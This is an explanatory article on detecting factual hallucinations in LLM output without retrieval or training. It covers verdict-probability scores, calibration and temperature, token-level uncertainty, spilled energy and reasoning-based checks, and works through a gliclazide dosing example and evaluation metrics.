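# Detecting LLM hallucinations without retrieval or training: the main families of methods and what they assume

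## What does it mean to check an answer without retrieval or training?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and in the process its weights come to store many facts that it can later reproduce without looking them up. It also writes fluent sentences that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Hallucination detection means finding these sentences.

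Checking an answer without retrieval or training means giving the finished answer to an ordinary LLM, sometimes the same one that wrote it, to judge. The check relies on that model's parametric knowledge, the facts it can reproduce or recognise from its weights alone. Other methods look the facts up or train a detector on statements that people have marked true or false. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator, and the model that judges it is called the checker.

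Using the same model to answer a question and check the answer is partly circular, because asking again won't recover a fact the model never learned. But recognising an error is a different task from avoiding it. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, cite earlier findings that a model may encode the correct answer internally even when it writes a wrong one, so a well-worded question might recover it.

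### Which errors count

The word "hallucination" has changed meaning more than once. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage the input document does not support, even a true one. Under that definition, a summary that adds a correct date missing from the article contains a hallucination. The same literature separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source.

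These definitions fit badly when people ask a chatbot open questions and there is no source document. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a later distinction between factuality (whether the text agrees with the real world) and faithfulness (whether it sticks to the input, the context and its own logic). Some researchers would exclude factuality from the concept of hallucination altogether. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination from factuality because judging factuality requires an external oracle, whereas one can judge hallucination by comparing the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

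Retrieval-free checkers aim to detect factual hallucinations, which are false statements in the output, whether or not they conflict with the prompt. An accurate summary of an article full of mistakes is therefore full of hallucinations, but a true statement that ignores the user's instructions is not one. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define the problem, attaches a date to the world knowledge that serves as the standard. This is sensible because the holder of an office changes while a model's weights do not. The objection about the oracle still stands, because a checker with no outside source can only estimate how likely a statement is to be false.

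### The task and what it rules out

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-form Hallucination Detection with Self-elicitation*, define the task's input as a user's question $Q$ and a response $R$ made up of sentences $r_1, r_2, \dots$. The output is a yes-or-no prediction $\hat y_i$ for each sentence and another, $\hat Y$, for the whole response, where "yes" means that it contains a factual error. Most methods first compute a hallucination score, which is higher when an error is more likely, and then use a threshold to turn the score into a prediction.

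Their paper also gives an example from an online healthcare platform, where a user asked when to take gliclazide, a tablet that lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes, and why. An LLM answered in seven sentences. Most were fine, explaining what the drug is and whom it suits, and advising the user to monitor blood sugar and leave the dose alone unless a doctor changes it. But the third sentence told the user to take it at any time of day, on an empty stomach or after meals. On its *Gliclazide* page, Britain's NHS advises patients to take the tablets after a meal, to avoid stomach problems, and to try to take them at the same time each day. The incorrect sentence is as fluent as the others, and nothing in its wording reveals the error.

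A checker that works under the restrictions has to catch that sentence without three kinds of help.

Checking an answer without retrieval excludes the best-known family of fact-checkers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a text into small facts and counts what fraction of them a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) works in much the same way but uses a search engine. Either one could look up the dosing advice for gliclazide. However, retrieval adds a delay, which Vazhentsev and colleagues put at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, and irrelevant search results can lead the checker to the wrong verdict.

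**No training.** This excludes fine-tuned models and also probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The standard case is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built by training a small feedforward network on the activations that true and false statements produce inside an LLM. Probes need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and Vazhentsev and colleagues report that such supervised methods often get worse on material unlike their training data. (Their own method, INTRA, does without retrieval but trains a classifier, so it falls outside the restriction too.)

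As a generator writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the gliclazide model had split its probability between "any time" and "the same time", a record of those probabilities would show it. Several detectors use this record. For example, claim-conditioned probability combines the probabilities of alternative words with a judgement of whether each alternative would change the meaning. Liu and colleagues exclude such methods from their comparison because the methods measure factuality during generation. A checker that starts from the finished text doesn't need the record, so it can check an answer pasted from another company's chatbot or written by a person.

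This last restriction separates two questions that are easy to confuse. A method that reads the generator's own probabilities measures how confident the generator was in its words, while a post-generation checker judges whether a statement is true, whoever wrote it. Vazhentsev and colleagues base their definition of fact-checking without retrieval on this difference. Their definition is stricter than that of Liu and colleagues because the score may depend only on the text of the claim. In the task of Liu and colleagues, methods can also use the user's question and the rest of the answer, and some depend on them.

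### From an answer to a score

Most of these checkers follow the same steps, and the gliclazide answer shows why each is there.

The checker may first discard sentences that contain nothing to check. For their medical data, Liu and colleagues prompt an LLM to sort each sentence by content (medical knowledge, a patient's own condition, lifestyle, other) so that they can leave out sentences such as expressions of sympathy before fact-checking. They keep every sentence in the other datasets.

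The next step is to prompt a model to rewrite each sentence as atomic claims, the smallest factual statements that make sense by themselves. This is useful because a sentence often makes several assertions, and some can be true while others are false. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The model also has to replace pronouns with the nouns they refer to, so "it is suitable for" becomes "gliclazide is suitable for". Liu and colleagues first have the model list the named entities in a sentence and then extract the claims about each, which is meant to keep it from dropping information.

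The seven gliclazide sentences yield ten claims in the published dataset. The bad third sentence gives two claims, that the drug can be taken at any time of day and that it can be taken with or without food. Splitting can also introduce errors. One claim from the fourth sentence names glargine, an insulin, instead of gliclazide, so a checker that judges it is judging something the generator never wrote. Belikova and Rykov treat splitting as part of the detector because how finely the text is cut determines which claims are checked, and a poor result may come from bad extraction as easily as from bad judgement.

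The checker then gives every claim a hallucination score. Write $\hat p_{i,j}$ for the score of claim $j$ in sentence $i$. Liu and colleagues combine the scores by taking the maximum, twice:

$$\hat y_i = \max_j \hat p_{i,j}, \qquad \hat Y = \max_i \hat y_i .$$

Suppose the two claims from the third sentence score 0.7 and 0.8, and the other eight all score below 0.3. The third sentence gets 0.8, and so does the whole answer, since the eight low scores don't reduce it.

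FActScore would give the same answer 80%, because eight of its ten claims are right. Min and colleagues argue for using the fraction because all-or-nothing scoring gives zero both to a text with two-thirds of its facts correct and to one with only a tenth correct. That objection is fair when comparing models, but the maximum seems the better rule for a patient about to swallow a tablet, who needs to know whether the answer contains any error at all.

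Using the maximum score makes false alarms more likely as answers get longer. Suppose a checker wrongly gives a high score to 5% of true claims, independently. An entirely correct answer with ten claims then raises a false alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%. With thirty claims, the probability is 79%. Real mistakes are surely not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a checker that does well on single claims can still raise frequent false alarms on long answers.

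### Three families of checker

The methods for scoring a claim differ in what text they give the checker, what the checker writes before its verdict, how they get a score from the result, and how many model calls they need.

| Family | What the checker receives | What it writes first | How the score is read | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration-based scoring | The claim alone | Nothing | Probability of the verdict "False" | One short call per claim |
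| Context-enhanced checking | The claim, plus earlier statements or earlier verdicts | Nothing new for this claim | The same probability | One per claim, with a longer prompt |
| Elicitation-based verification | The claim, and in some methods the user's question | Reasoning, answers to questions, or fresh versions of the answer | The same probability after the extra text, or the amount of disagreement | From one long call per claim to dozens per answer |

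For gliclazide, calibration-based scoring asks the checker whether the drug can be taken at any time of day and measures the probability it assigns to "False". Context-enhanced checking puts the earlier sentences before that question, including the information that gliclazide is a blood-sugar drug for type 2 diabetes. Elicitation can have the checker reason step by step about how the drug works, write and answer its own question, such as whether patients should take gliclazide with food, or answer the user's original question several more times. If the new answers keep mentioning meals, the claim looks doubtful. Methods that rely on such disagreement are called consistency methods.

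The number of calls varies widely between methods. Asking directly about each of the seven sentences takes seven calls, and only the first output token of each matters. SelfCheckGPT, a consistency method, generates five complete new answers in the version that Liu and colleagues ran. It then compares every sentence with every new answer, which adds 35 short checks. Generating the new answers takes most of the computation, since each may run to hundreds of tokens.

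This grouping follows the baselines in the paper by Liu and colleagues, who ended every method with the same final question so that only the preceding steps would differ. The grouping is convenient, but their own method, SelfElicit, belongs to two families because it feeds text from earlier elicitation back in as context. Their literature review also divides the field differently, into token probabilities, uncertainty expressed in words, and consistency of meaning across samples.

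Many other researchers sort detectors by how much access to the model they need. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark covering 16 detectors, use three levels:

- Black-box methods use only the text that goes in and comes out, so they work with any model, including closed commercial ones.
- Grey-box methods also use output probabilities. Commercial programming interfaces commonly expose these, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026).
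- White-box methods use hidden states, attention patterns or other internals, which in practice usually means running the model oneself.

Consistency methods can run on text alone, but calibration-based scoring needs the probability of a verdict. Li and colleagues therefore classify calibration-based scoring as grey-box, and *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) does the same. Belikova and Rykov classify it as white-box because their scheme has only two levels, and anything that needs more than plain text counts as white-box. A reader comparing papers has to check how each one defines these terms.

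More access to a model does not reliably improve detection. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues found average scores of 66.5 for grey-box methods, 66.1 for black-box methods and 65.9 for white-box methods, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. Scores varied far more between individual detectors than between the three groups.

### How researchers measure success

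That scale is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, given here as a percentage. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half.

If a method gives two false claims scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one false and one true claim. The false claim at 0.9 scores higher than all three true ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC requires no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales.

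A checker in use does need a threshold, and F1 measures how well it performs at a given one. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, recall is the share of false claims that get flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. With a threshold of 0.5 on the five claims above, the checker flags 0.9 and 0.6. One of those is false, and the checker misses one other false claim, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 also flags the claim at 0.4, which raises precision to 2/3, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.8, even though the scores are the same. Liu and colleagues pick the threshold that gives the best F1 on a separate validation set, which for their medical data means 270 labelled answers, so a method "without training" can still need labelled data.

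F1 also depends on how common errors are. In the medical test set, 24.6% of the answers contain an error, so a checker that flags every answer has a precision of 0.246, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.395. Several baselines in Liu and colleagues' results get exactly this F1, which a reader who didn't know the error rate might mistake for modest skill.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision over all levels of recall. Like AUROC, it needs no threshold, but like F1, it depends on how rare errors are. A checker that assigns scores at random gets an AUROC of about 0.5 on any dataset. Its PR-AUC is roughly the share of false items, which is about 0.04 for sentences in the medical test set, where errors are rare, and about 0.76 for the WikiBio biographies, where most sentences contain an error. When errors are rare, PR-AUC gives a better idea than AUROC of how many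 false alarms a user will see.

None of these measures asks whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of error. Expected calibration error does. One sorts the claims into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of claims in it that are actually false, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share false}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\bigr| .$$

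With two bins divided at 0.5, the gap is 0.10 in the lower bin, which holds three claims, and 0.25 in the upper bin, which holds two, so the ECE is 0.16. Dividing all five scores by ten preserves their order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But every score is now a very low probability of error, even though two of the five claims are false, and the ECE rises to 0.36.

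## How does a model's true-or-false probability become a hallucination score?

The simplest checker puts one claim in a prompt, asks whether it is true, and offers three answers: True, False and Not sure. It doesn't need a written reply. Before a model outputs its first token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those logits into probabilities. The checker keeps only the three answers, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one, and takes the share that belongs to "False" as the hallucination score:

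$$s = \frac{e^{z_F}}{e^{z_T} + e^{z_F} + e^{z_N}}$$

Here $z_T$, $z_F$ and $z_N$ are the logits for True, False and Not sure. Suppose the claim is that gliclazide lowers blood sugar, and the logits are 2 for True, 1 for False and 0 for Not sure. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the score is 2.72/11.11, or about 0.24. The written verdict would be "True", but the score also shows how close the decision was, so it can be used to rank claims that all got the same verdict.

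The third option, "Not sure", can give a claim a low score even when the model puts more probability on "False" than on "True". For example, an obscure claim with logits of 0 for "True", 1 for "False" and 4 for "Not sure" scores 0.05, well below the blood-sugar claim. Without the "Not sure" option, it would score 0.73. Because the score is only the probability of "False", a low score can mean either that the claim looks true to the model or that the model is very unsure.

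Implementation details also affect the score. "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front are different tokens to most models, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of such variants before comparing "True" with "False". *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) asks a model whether its answer is correct, tells it to reply only Yes or No, and divides the probability of "Yes" by the total for both words. This rescaling is just as important, because a model that tends to open its replies with some other word gives "Yes" a lower raw probability whether or not the answer is correct. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rescaling raised the AUROC of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 0.52 to 0.78 but made no difference for GLM-4-9B.

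### Where the score comes from

The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They defined P(True) as the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct, so a hallucination score is one minus P(True). They used four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Nearly all their experiments used pure language models, which had learned to continue text but had not been further trained as chat assistants.

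The researchers first tested ordinary multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed lettered options, the probabilities the largest models assigned matched how often each option was right. But this task only requires comparing the listed options, while a fact-checker has to judge one statement by itself. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely.

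So they had the model judge one answer at a time. Their prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, lists "(A) True" and "(B) False" with no "Not sure" option, and ends just before the letter the model would choose. For the first test they used the correct answer to each question and one randomly chosen wrong answer. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

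Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge their own answers. The tasks were TriviaQA, simple arithmetic, school maths problems (GSM8K), short Python programs (HumanEval), and Lambada, where the model fills in a passage's missing word. This was harder, and the paper notes that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. In another experiment, models of each size judged answers from models of every size, and the answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong. It makes sense that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge, since it usually writes a wrong answer because its weights make that answer likely, and the same weights then produce the verdict.

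With no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot), P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers, though it still tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Putting twenty solved examples in the prompt (few-shot) mainly fixed the calibration and had less effect on AUROC. Those examples came from the test set and were labeled as right or wrong. This method requires no training, but someone still has to check twenty answers from the same kind of task.

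Another addition, which needs no labels, is to show the model some of its other answers. The researchers sampled five answers to a question and showed the model all five before asking whether one of them was true. For example, a model judging whether James Monroe was the third US president would also see that two of its other answers were Thomas Jefferson. This helped considerably on short-answer tasks and less on maths problems and code, where answers are long.

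Larger models did better at almost all of this. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them, at least on these tasks.

### Temperature, and why calibration is not detection

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on chat-style models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards responses that people prefer. Calibration looked very poor. Dividing every logit by 2.5 before applying softmax fixed much of the problem, and the same divisor worked on three different tests. Dividing the logits this way is called temperature scaling, and the divisor $T$ is the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, which helps when a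 model's probabilities are too extreme.

With two options, temperature scaling cannot change the AUROC. The score becomes

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(z_T - z_F)/T}},$$

which depends only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing all the gaps by the same positive number leaves them in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. With a third option, each score depends on two gaps, and the order can change. The table compares the blood-sugar claim with a claim about the drug's side effects whose logits are 2.5 for True, 1 for False and −3 for Not sure.

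| | Three options, T = 1 | Three options, T = 2.5 | Two options, T = 1 | Two options, T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-sugar claim | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Side-effect claim | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

With two options, the blood-sugar claim has the higher score at both temperatures, but with three, the side-effect claim overtakes it at the higher temperature. Raising the temperature takes probability away from "True" for both claims. For the blood-sugar claim, much of it goes to "Not sure", which rises to 0.21. For the side-effect claim, "Not sure" started so low that it reaches only 0.07, which leaves more for "False". The higher temperature therefore corrects the order of this pair if the side-effect claim is the false one, and spoils it if that claim is the true one.

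A checker can be well calibrated but bad at detecting errors, and vice versa. If it gave every sentence in the medical test set a score of 0.04, roughly the share that contain an error, it would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for finding them. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, reports that the method ranked second of six by AUROC had an expected calibration error of 0.372, while the best-calibrated method, with an error of 0.083 after a correction to its scores, ranked fourth.

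A hospital that only wants the ten most suspicious claims at the top of a reviewer's list doesn't need calibrated scores, because only the order matters. Calibration becomes necessary if the hospital wants to tell a patient that a sentence has a 20% chance of being wrong, since the probability itself must then be accurate. Choosing a suitable temperature for this calibration requires labelled examples.

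### Other ways to read confidence

Another way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is, and it writes something like "80%". This requires only the model's text output, not its token probabilities. The version that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested gives the model ten examples and tells it to reason before it gives a score. But the model generates "80%" the way it generates any other text, so the number may not match the probability it would give to "True". Round numbers also tend to give many claims the same score.

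Other methods skip the question and look at how likely the words of the claim were. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the usual formulas. If $P(x_j)$ is the probability of word $j$ given everything before it, and the claim $C$ has $|C|$ words, then

$$\text{sequence score} = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} P(x_j), \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \log P(x_j)\Bigr).$$

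Sequence score and perplexity are both higher when the words are less likely, but they treat length differently. A three-word claim with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a sequence score of 0.64 and a perplexity of 1.41. A six-word claim in which every word has a probability of 0.8 has a sequence score of 0.74 and a perplexity of 1.25. The longer claim is therefore more suspicious by sequence score but less suspicious by perplexity. The sequence score is one minus the product of the word probabilities, and that product can only fall as words are added, so the score penalises long claims. Perplexity averages over the words, so several likely words can offset one doubtful date.

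Neither measure separates doubt about a fact from doubt about how to phrase it, so "gliclazide lowers blood sugar" and "gliclazide reduces glucose levels" may get quite different scores. Fadeeva and colleagues propose claim-conditioned probability to try to remove this effect. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about the next word: which kind of fact to mention, which synonym to use, and what the fact is. Only the last should count against a claim.

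Suppose a model is writing a biography and has reached "she graduated in". It gives 0.4 to "painting", 0.2 to "art", 0.2 to "sculpture" and 0.2 to "1998", and it picks "painting". The method tries each alternative in the sentence and passes the result to a natural language inference model, which labels whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Let's say it decides that "art" means much the same here, that "sculpture" contradicts "painting", and that "1998" is a different sort of fact. The method then divides the probability of the words with the same meaning by the probability of all the words that answer the same question:

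$$\frac{0.4 + 0.2}{0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2} = 0.75.$$

The plain probability of "painting" was only 0.4, but much of that uncertainty was not about what she studied. To score a whole claim, the method multiplies these values across the claim's words, counting function words such as "the" as 1, and subtracts the product from 1. In an example biography of Madonna, the method highlighted an incorrect number of Grammy awards, while the plain sequence score highlighted a correct claim. Fadeeva and colleagues report strong improvements over the simpler scores on biographies from seven models in four languages.

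The method depends on the generator having hesitated. If a model learned a popular misconception and writes it without any serious alternative, claim-conditioned probability will be close to 1. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, acknowledge the same weakness in an even cheaper signal. They take one answer to a short factual question, find the first token that carries content, and measure how widely the model spread its probability among the leading candidates there. On two sets of trivia questions and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this did as well as or slightly better than comparing the meanings of ten extra answers. A confident falsehood gets past it, however, and a long answer has no single token on which everything depends. (This is the first token of the answer, and P(True) uses the first token of a later verdict on that answer.)

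Comparisons between these readings have given different results for different models. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, ran an early systematic comparison on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. To test judgements of truth, they used 13,600 short statements based on Wikipedia, half of them made false by swapping in another item of the same kind, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". Trained probes did best, beating sequence probability by an average of 0.3 in area under the precision–recall curve, where chance was 0.5. Only the stated confidence of one Mistral model came close. Among the methods without training, sequence probability did best only for models without instruction tuning. For instruction-tuned models, Mahaut and colleagues recommend either asking the model to state its confidence or asking whether the statement is true and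 measuring the probability of a "Yes".

Their ranking is now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the false statements are cruder than most chatbot errors. They also used the raw probability of "Yes" without dividing it by the total for "Yes" and "No". They may therefore have underrated that method, since the rescaling helped some models considerably in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Their finding about rewording is likely to stay relevant longer. When they rephrased each statement about eight ways, confidence in some facts hardly moved, but for others it varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured this with the probe, their most reliable method, so rewording a claim can change other confidence scores as well as its sequence probability.

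Asking a model whether its answer is true doesn't always give better-calibrated scores than reading its word probabilities. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports a calibration error of 0.06 to 0.08 for true-or-false self-checks by the small model Phi-2, against 0.13 for the average likelihood of its answers. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the self-checks did worse, with an error of 0.28 against 0.12.

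### How training after pretraining changes the score

The RLHF result from 2022 raised the question of whether a model's last stage of training determines how far its probabilities can be trusted. Xie and colleagues argue that it does. For example, a model might face a type of question where "Yes" is the right reply 70% of the time, with no way to tell which times those are. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example replies, and its loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of exactly 0.7, which is the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for each correct reply. A model that says "Yes" 70% of the time is right on 58% of these questions ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$), while one that always says "Yes" is right on 70%, so the reward pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1.

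They make a similar case about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. DPO rewards a larger gap between the two responses and does not require either one's probability to match a frequency in the data.

For the experiment they took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model whose original training had ended with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, and trained it further in three separate ways on the same data. The data covered seven tasks along with questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

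| Version of the model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After more GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The gain from supervised fine-tuning is large. GRPO and DPO did less harm than the paper's abstract suggests when it says that both "degraded confidence reliability". GRPO left AUROC unchanged, DPO lowered it slightly, and calibration error fell with both. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to higher accuracy, because an overconfident model that is right more often is less overconfident. That's plausible, but the experiment is then stronger evidence that supervised training repairs calibration than that further reinforcement learning damages it. The supervised model was also trained on the same seven tasks, so the benefit may well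 be smaller on unfamiliar material.

The released model's scores have an overly sharp distribution. On TriviaQA, 25% of its answers had a confidence below 0.1 and 30.6% had one below 0.9, so fewer than 6% lay in between. Moving a threshold within that range would therefore change how very few answers are classified. After supervised fine-tuning, 1.6% of answers had a confidence below 0.1 and 83.5% had one below 0.9, so about 82% lay in between.

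A temperature would spread those scores out, but it wouldn't match everything fine-tuning did. AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.829 to 0.908 after fine-tuning, and a temperature couldn't have produced that gain because it doesn't change the order of the scores when there are only two options. Fine-tuning also changed some of the answers the model was judging, so the two figures aren't for quite the same task. Fine-tuning isn't available to a method without training, but a user can still pick a checker whose developer finished with supervised training, or use the order of the scores, which was already fairly good in the released model.

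### Spilled energy

All the scores so far use probabilities after softmax. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, go back one step to the raw logits. Their method needs no training and no question to the model, and its starting point is the chain rule of probability:

$$P(x_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}) = \frac{P(\text{text up to } x_i)}{P(\text{text before } x_i)}.$$

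Softmax has the same shape. The numerator is the exponential of the chosen token's logit, and the denominator is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Minut and colleagues treat the two fractions as matching part by part. On that reading, the numerator when the model writes "Rome" stands for all the text up to and including "Rome". At the next step, the denominator stands for everything written so far, which is the same text. The two quantities should therefore be equal, but the model computes them at different moments and nothing in training forces them to agree. The gap between them is the spilled energy. (The name comes from energy-based models, a class of model in physics-inspired terms where low energy means high probability.)

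The method compares the logit of the chosen token with the logarithm of the next step's denominator. If the logit for "Rome" is 12 and the logarithm at the next step is 15, the gap is 3.

The theory is less compelling than it first appears. Adding 5 to every logit at one step changes the gap by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax cancels it out. Two models could therefore assign the same probability to every text and have completely different spilled energy. Since a gap doesn't show that a model has broken the rules of probability, experiments have to show whether it reveals errors.

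Spilled energy did well in some of Minut and colleagues' experiments. They changed the correct results of long sums by random amounts, and spilled energy distinguished right results from wrong ones even when the error was between 1 and 10. They then tested it on nine existing benchmarks covering trivia, reasoning, maths, film reviews and other material. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, spilled energy had an average AUROC of 77.5 (guessing scores 50), compared with 63.4 for the chosen token's logit, 65.6 for probes trained on other tasks and 55.9 for P(True). For Llama-3-Instruct, spilled energy averaged 73.2 and P(True) averaged 51.3.

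The results behind these averages vary widely. Llama-3-Instruct scored 87 on TriviaQA but 48 on film reviews, and both instruction-tuned models were near chance on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. For the Mistral model without instruction tuning, the next-step denominator alone outperformed the gap on average.

The method also requires choosing which tokens to measure. Spilled energy gives false alarms on punctuation and at the beginnings of sentences, where many continuations are reasonable, so Minut and colleagues ask the model for a brief answer and measure only the tokens that contain it. They report an improvement of about 24% from this step. Finding the right tokens is easy when the answer is "Rome". In the advice about gliclazide, the mistake lies in "any time of day", and someone would first have to identify those words as the ones to measure.

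Their weak results for P(True) are hard to reconcile with those of Xie and colleagues. On TriviaQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 46 for Llama-3-Instruct, slightly worse than guessing, while the rescaled "Yes" score for Qwen3-4B reached 83. The models, prompts and judged answers all differ. A reported result for "P(True)" is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens the researchers compared and how.

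### What an interface has to provide

The table lists what each of these scores requires from a programming interface (API), because the categories black-box, grey-box and white-box are too coarse to show which scores a particular API allows.

| Reading | What the interface must return |
|---|---|
| P(True) and other first-token verdicts | Probabilities of the leading candidates for one output token |
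| Sampled verdicts | Text only, several times |
| Stated confidence | Text only |
| Sequence probability and perplexity | The probability of every token in the claim |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Probabilities of the alternatives at every word, plus a separate inference model |
| Spilled energy | Raw logits for the whole vocabulary at successive steps |

P(True) needs little access to the model's outputs. Xie and colleagues have the model generate a single token and request the twenty most likely candidates, treating any answer outside those twenty as having zero probability. Sequence probability needs more access when the model didn't generate the text, because the interface then has to report probabilities for words the user supplies. Spilled energy needs the most access. Interfaces that expose probabilities usually report log probabilities, calculated after softmax has removed the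 overall level of the logits, so the gap that spilled energy measures can't be recovered from them.

Xie and colleagues warn that some interfaces may not return probabilities, so it is worth checking the exact model before building a checker around P(True). Without them, one can estimate the probability of a verdict by asking the model repeatedly. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* samples ten verdicts and uses one minus the share of "True" verdicts as the score. Ten samples allow only eleven different scores, and chance affects them heavily. If the model's real probability of answering "False" is 0.24, ten independent samples will contain between one and four "False" answers about 87% of the time, so the same claim could easily score 0.1 once and 0.4 the next time.

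## Does making the model reason or question itself improve the check?

A checker that must answer "True" or "False" immediately has a single pass through its network to find the relevant fact. Elicitation-based verification gives it more passes by having it first write something related to the claim, such as a chain of reasoning or the answer to a question. The checker then predicts its verdict from the claim and everything it has written. The extra text comes from the same weights, so it helps mainly when the model has learned facts that it fails to use in an immediate verdict.

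### Facts a model holds but does not reach

Such facts are common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it without that passage. Two of the four asked for the fact in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without "thinking" (writing out reasoning before the answer). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know.

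Reasoning may help a fact-checker less, because the claim already proposes an answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list. But when the proposed answer is wrong, as in the advice about gliclazide, the checker may still have to recall the right one to reject the claim.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with simple factual questions that need no deduction. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. More filler helped only up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on the first set.

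The rest of the benefit comes from related facts. When Gekhman and colleagues asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without reasoning named the wrong man. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. They then extracted the facts from the reasoning, deleted any that gave the answer away, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. It answered correctly again, while filler of the same length did not help. Across their questions, short lists of such facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

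### Chain-of-thought and Fact-and-Reflection

Chain-of-thought checking is the simplest way to use this effect. The model is prompted to reason about the claim step by step and then choose True, False or Not sure. The score is the probability it assigns to "False" when it makes that choice. For the claim that patients can take gliclazide at any time of day, with or without food, a useful chain might be that the drug makes the pancreas release insulin, which lowers blood sugar, so a dose without food could lower it too far and patients should take it with a meal.

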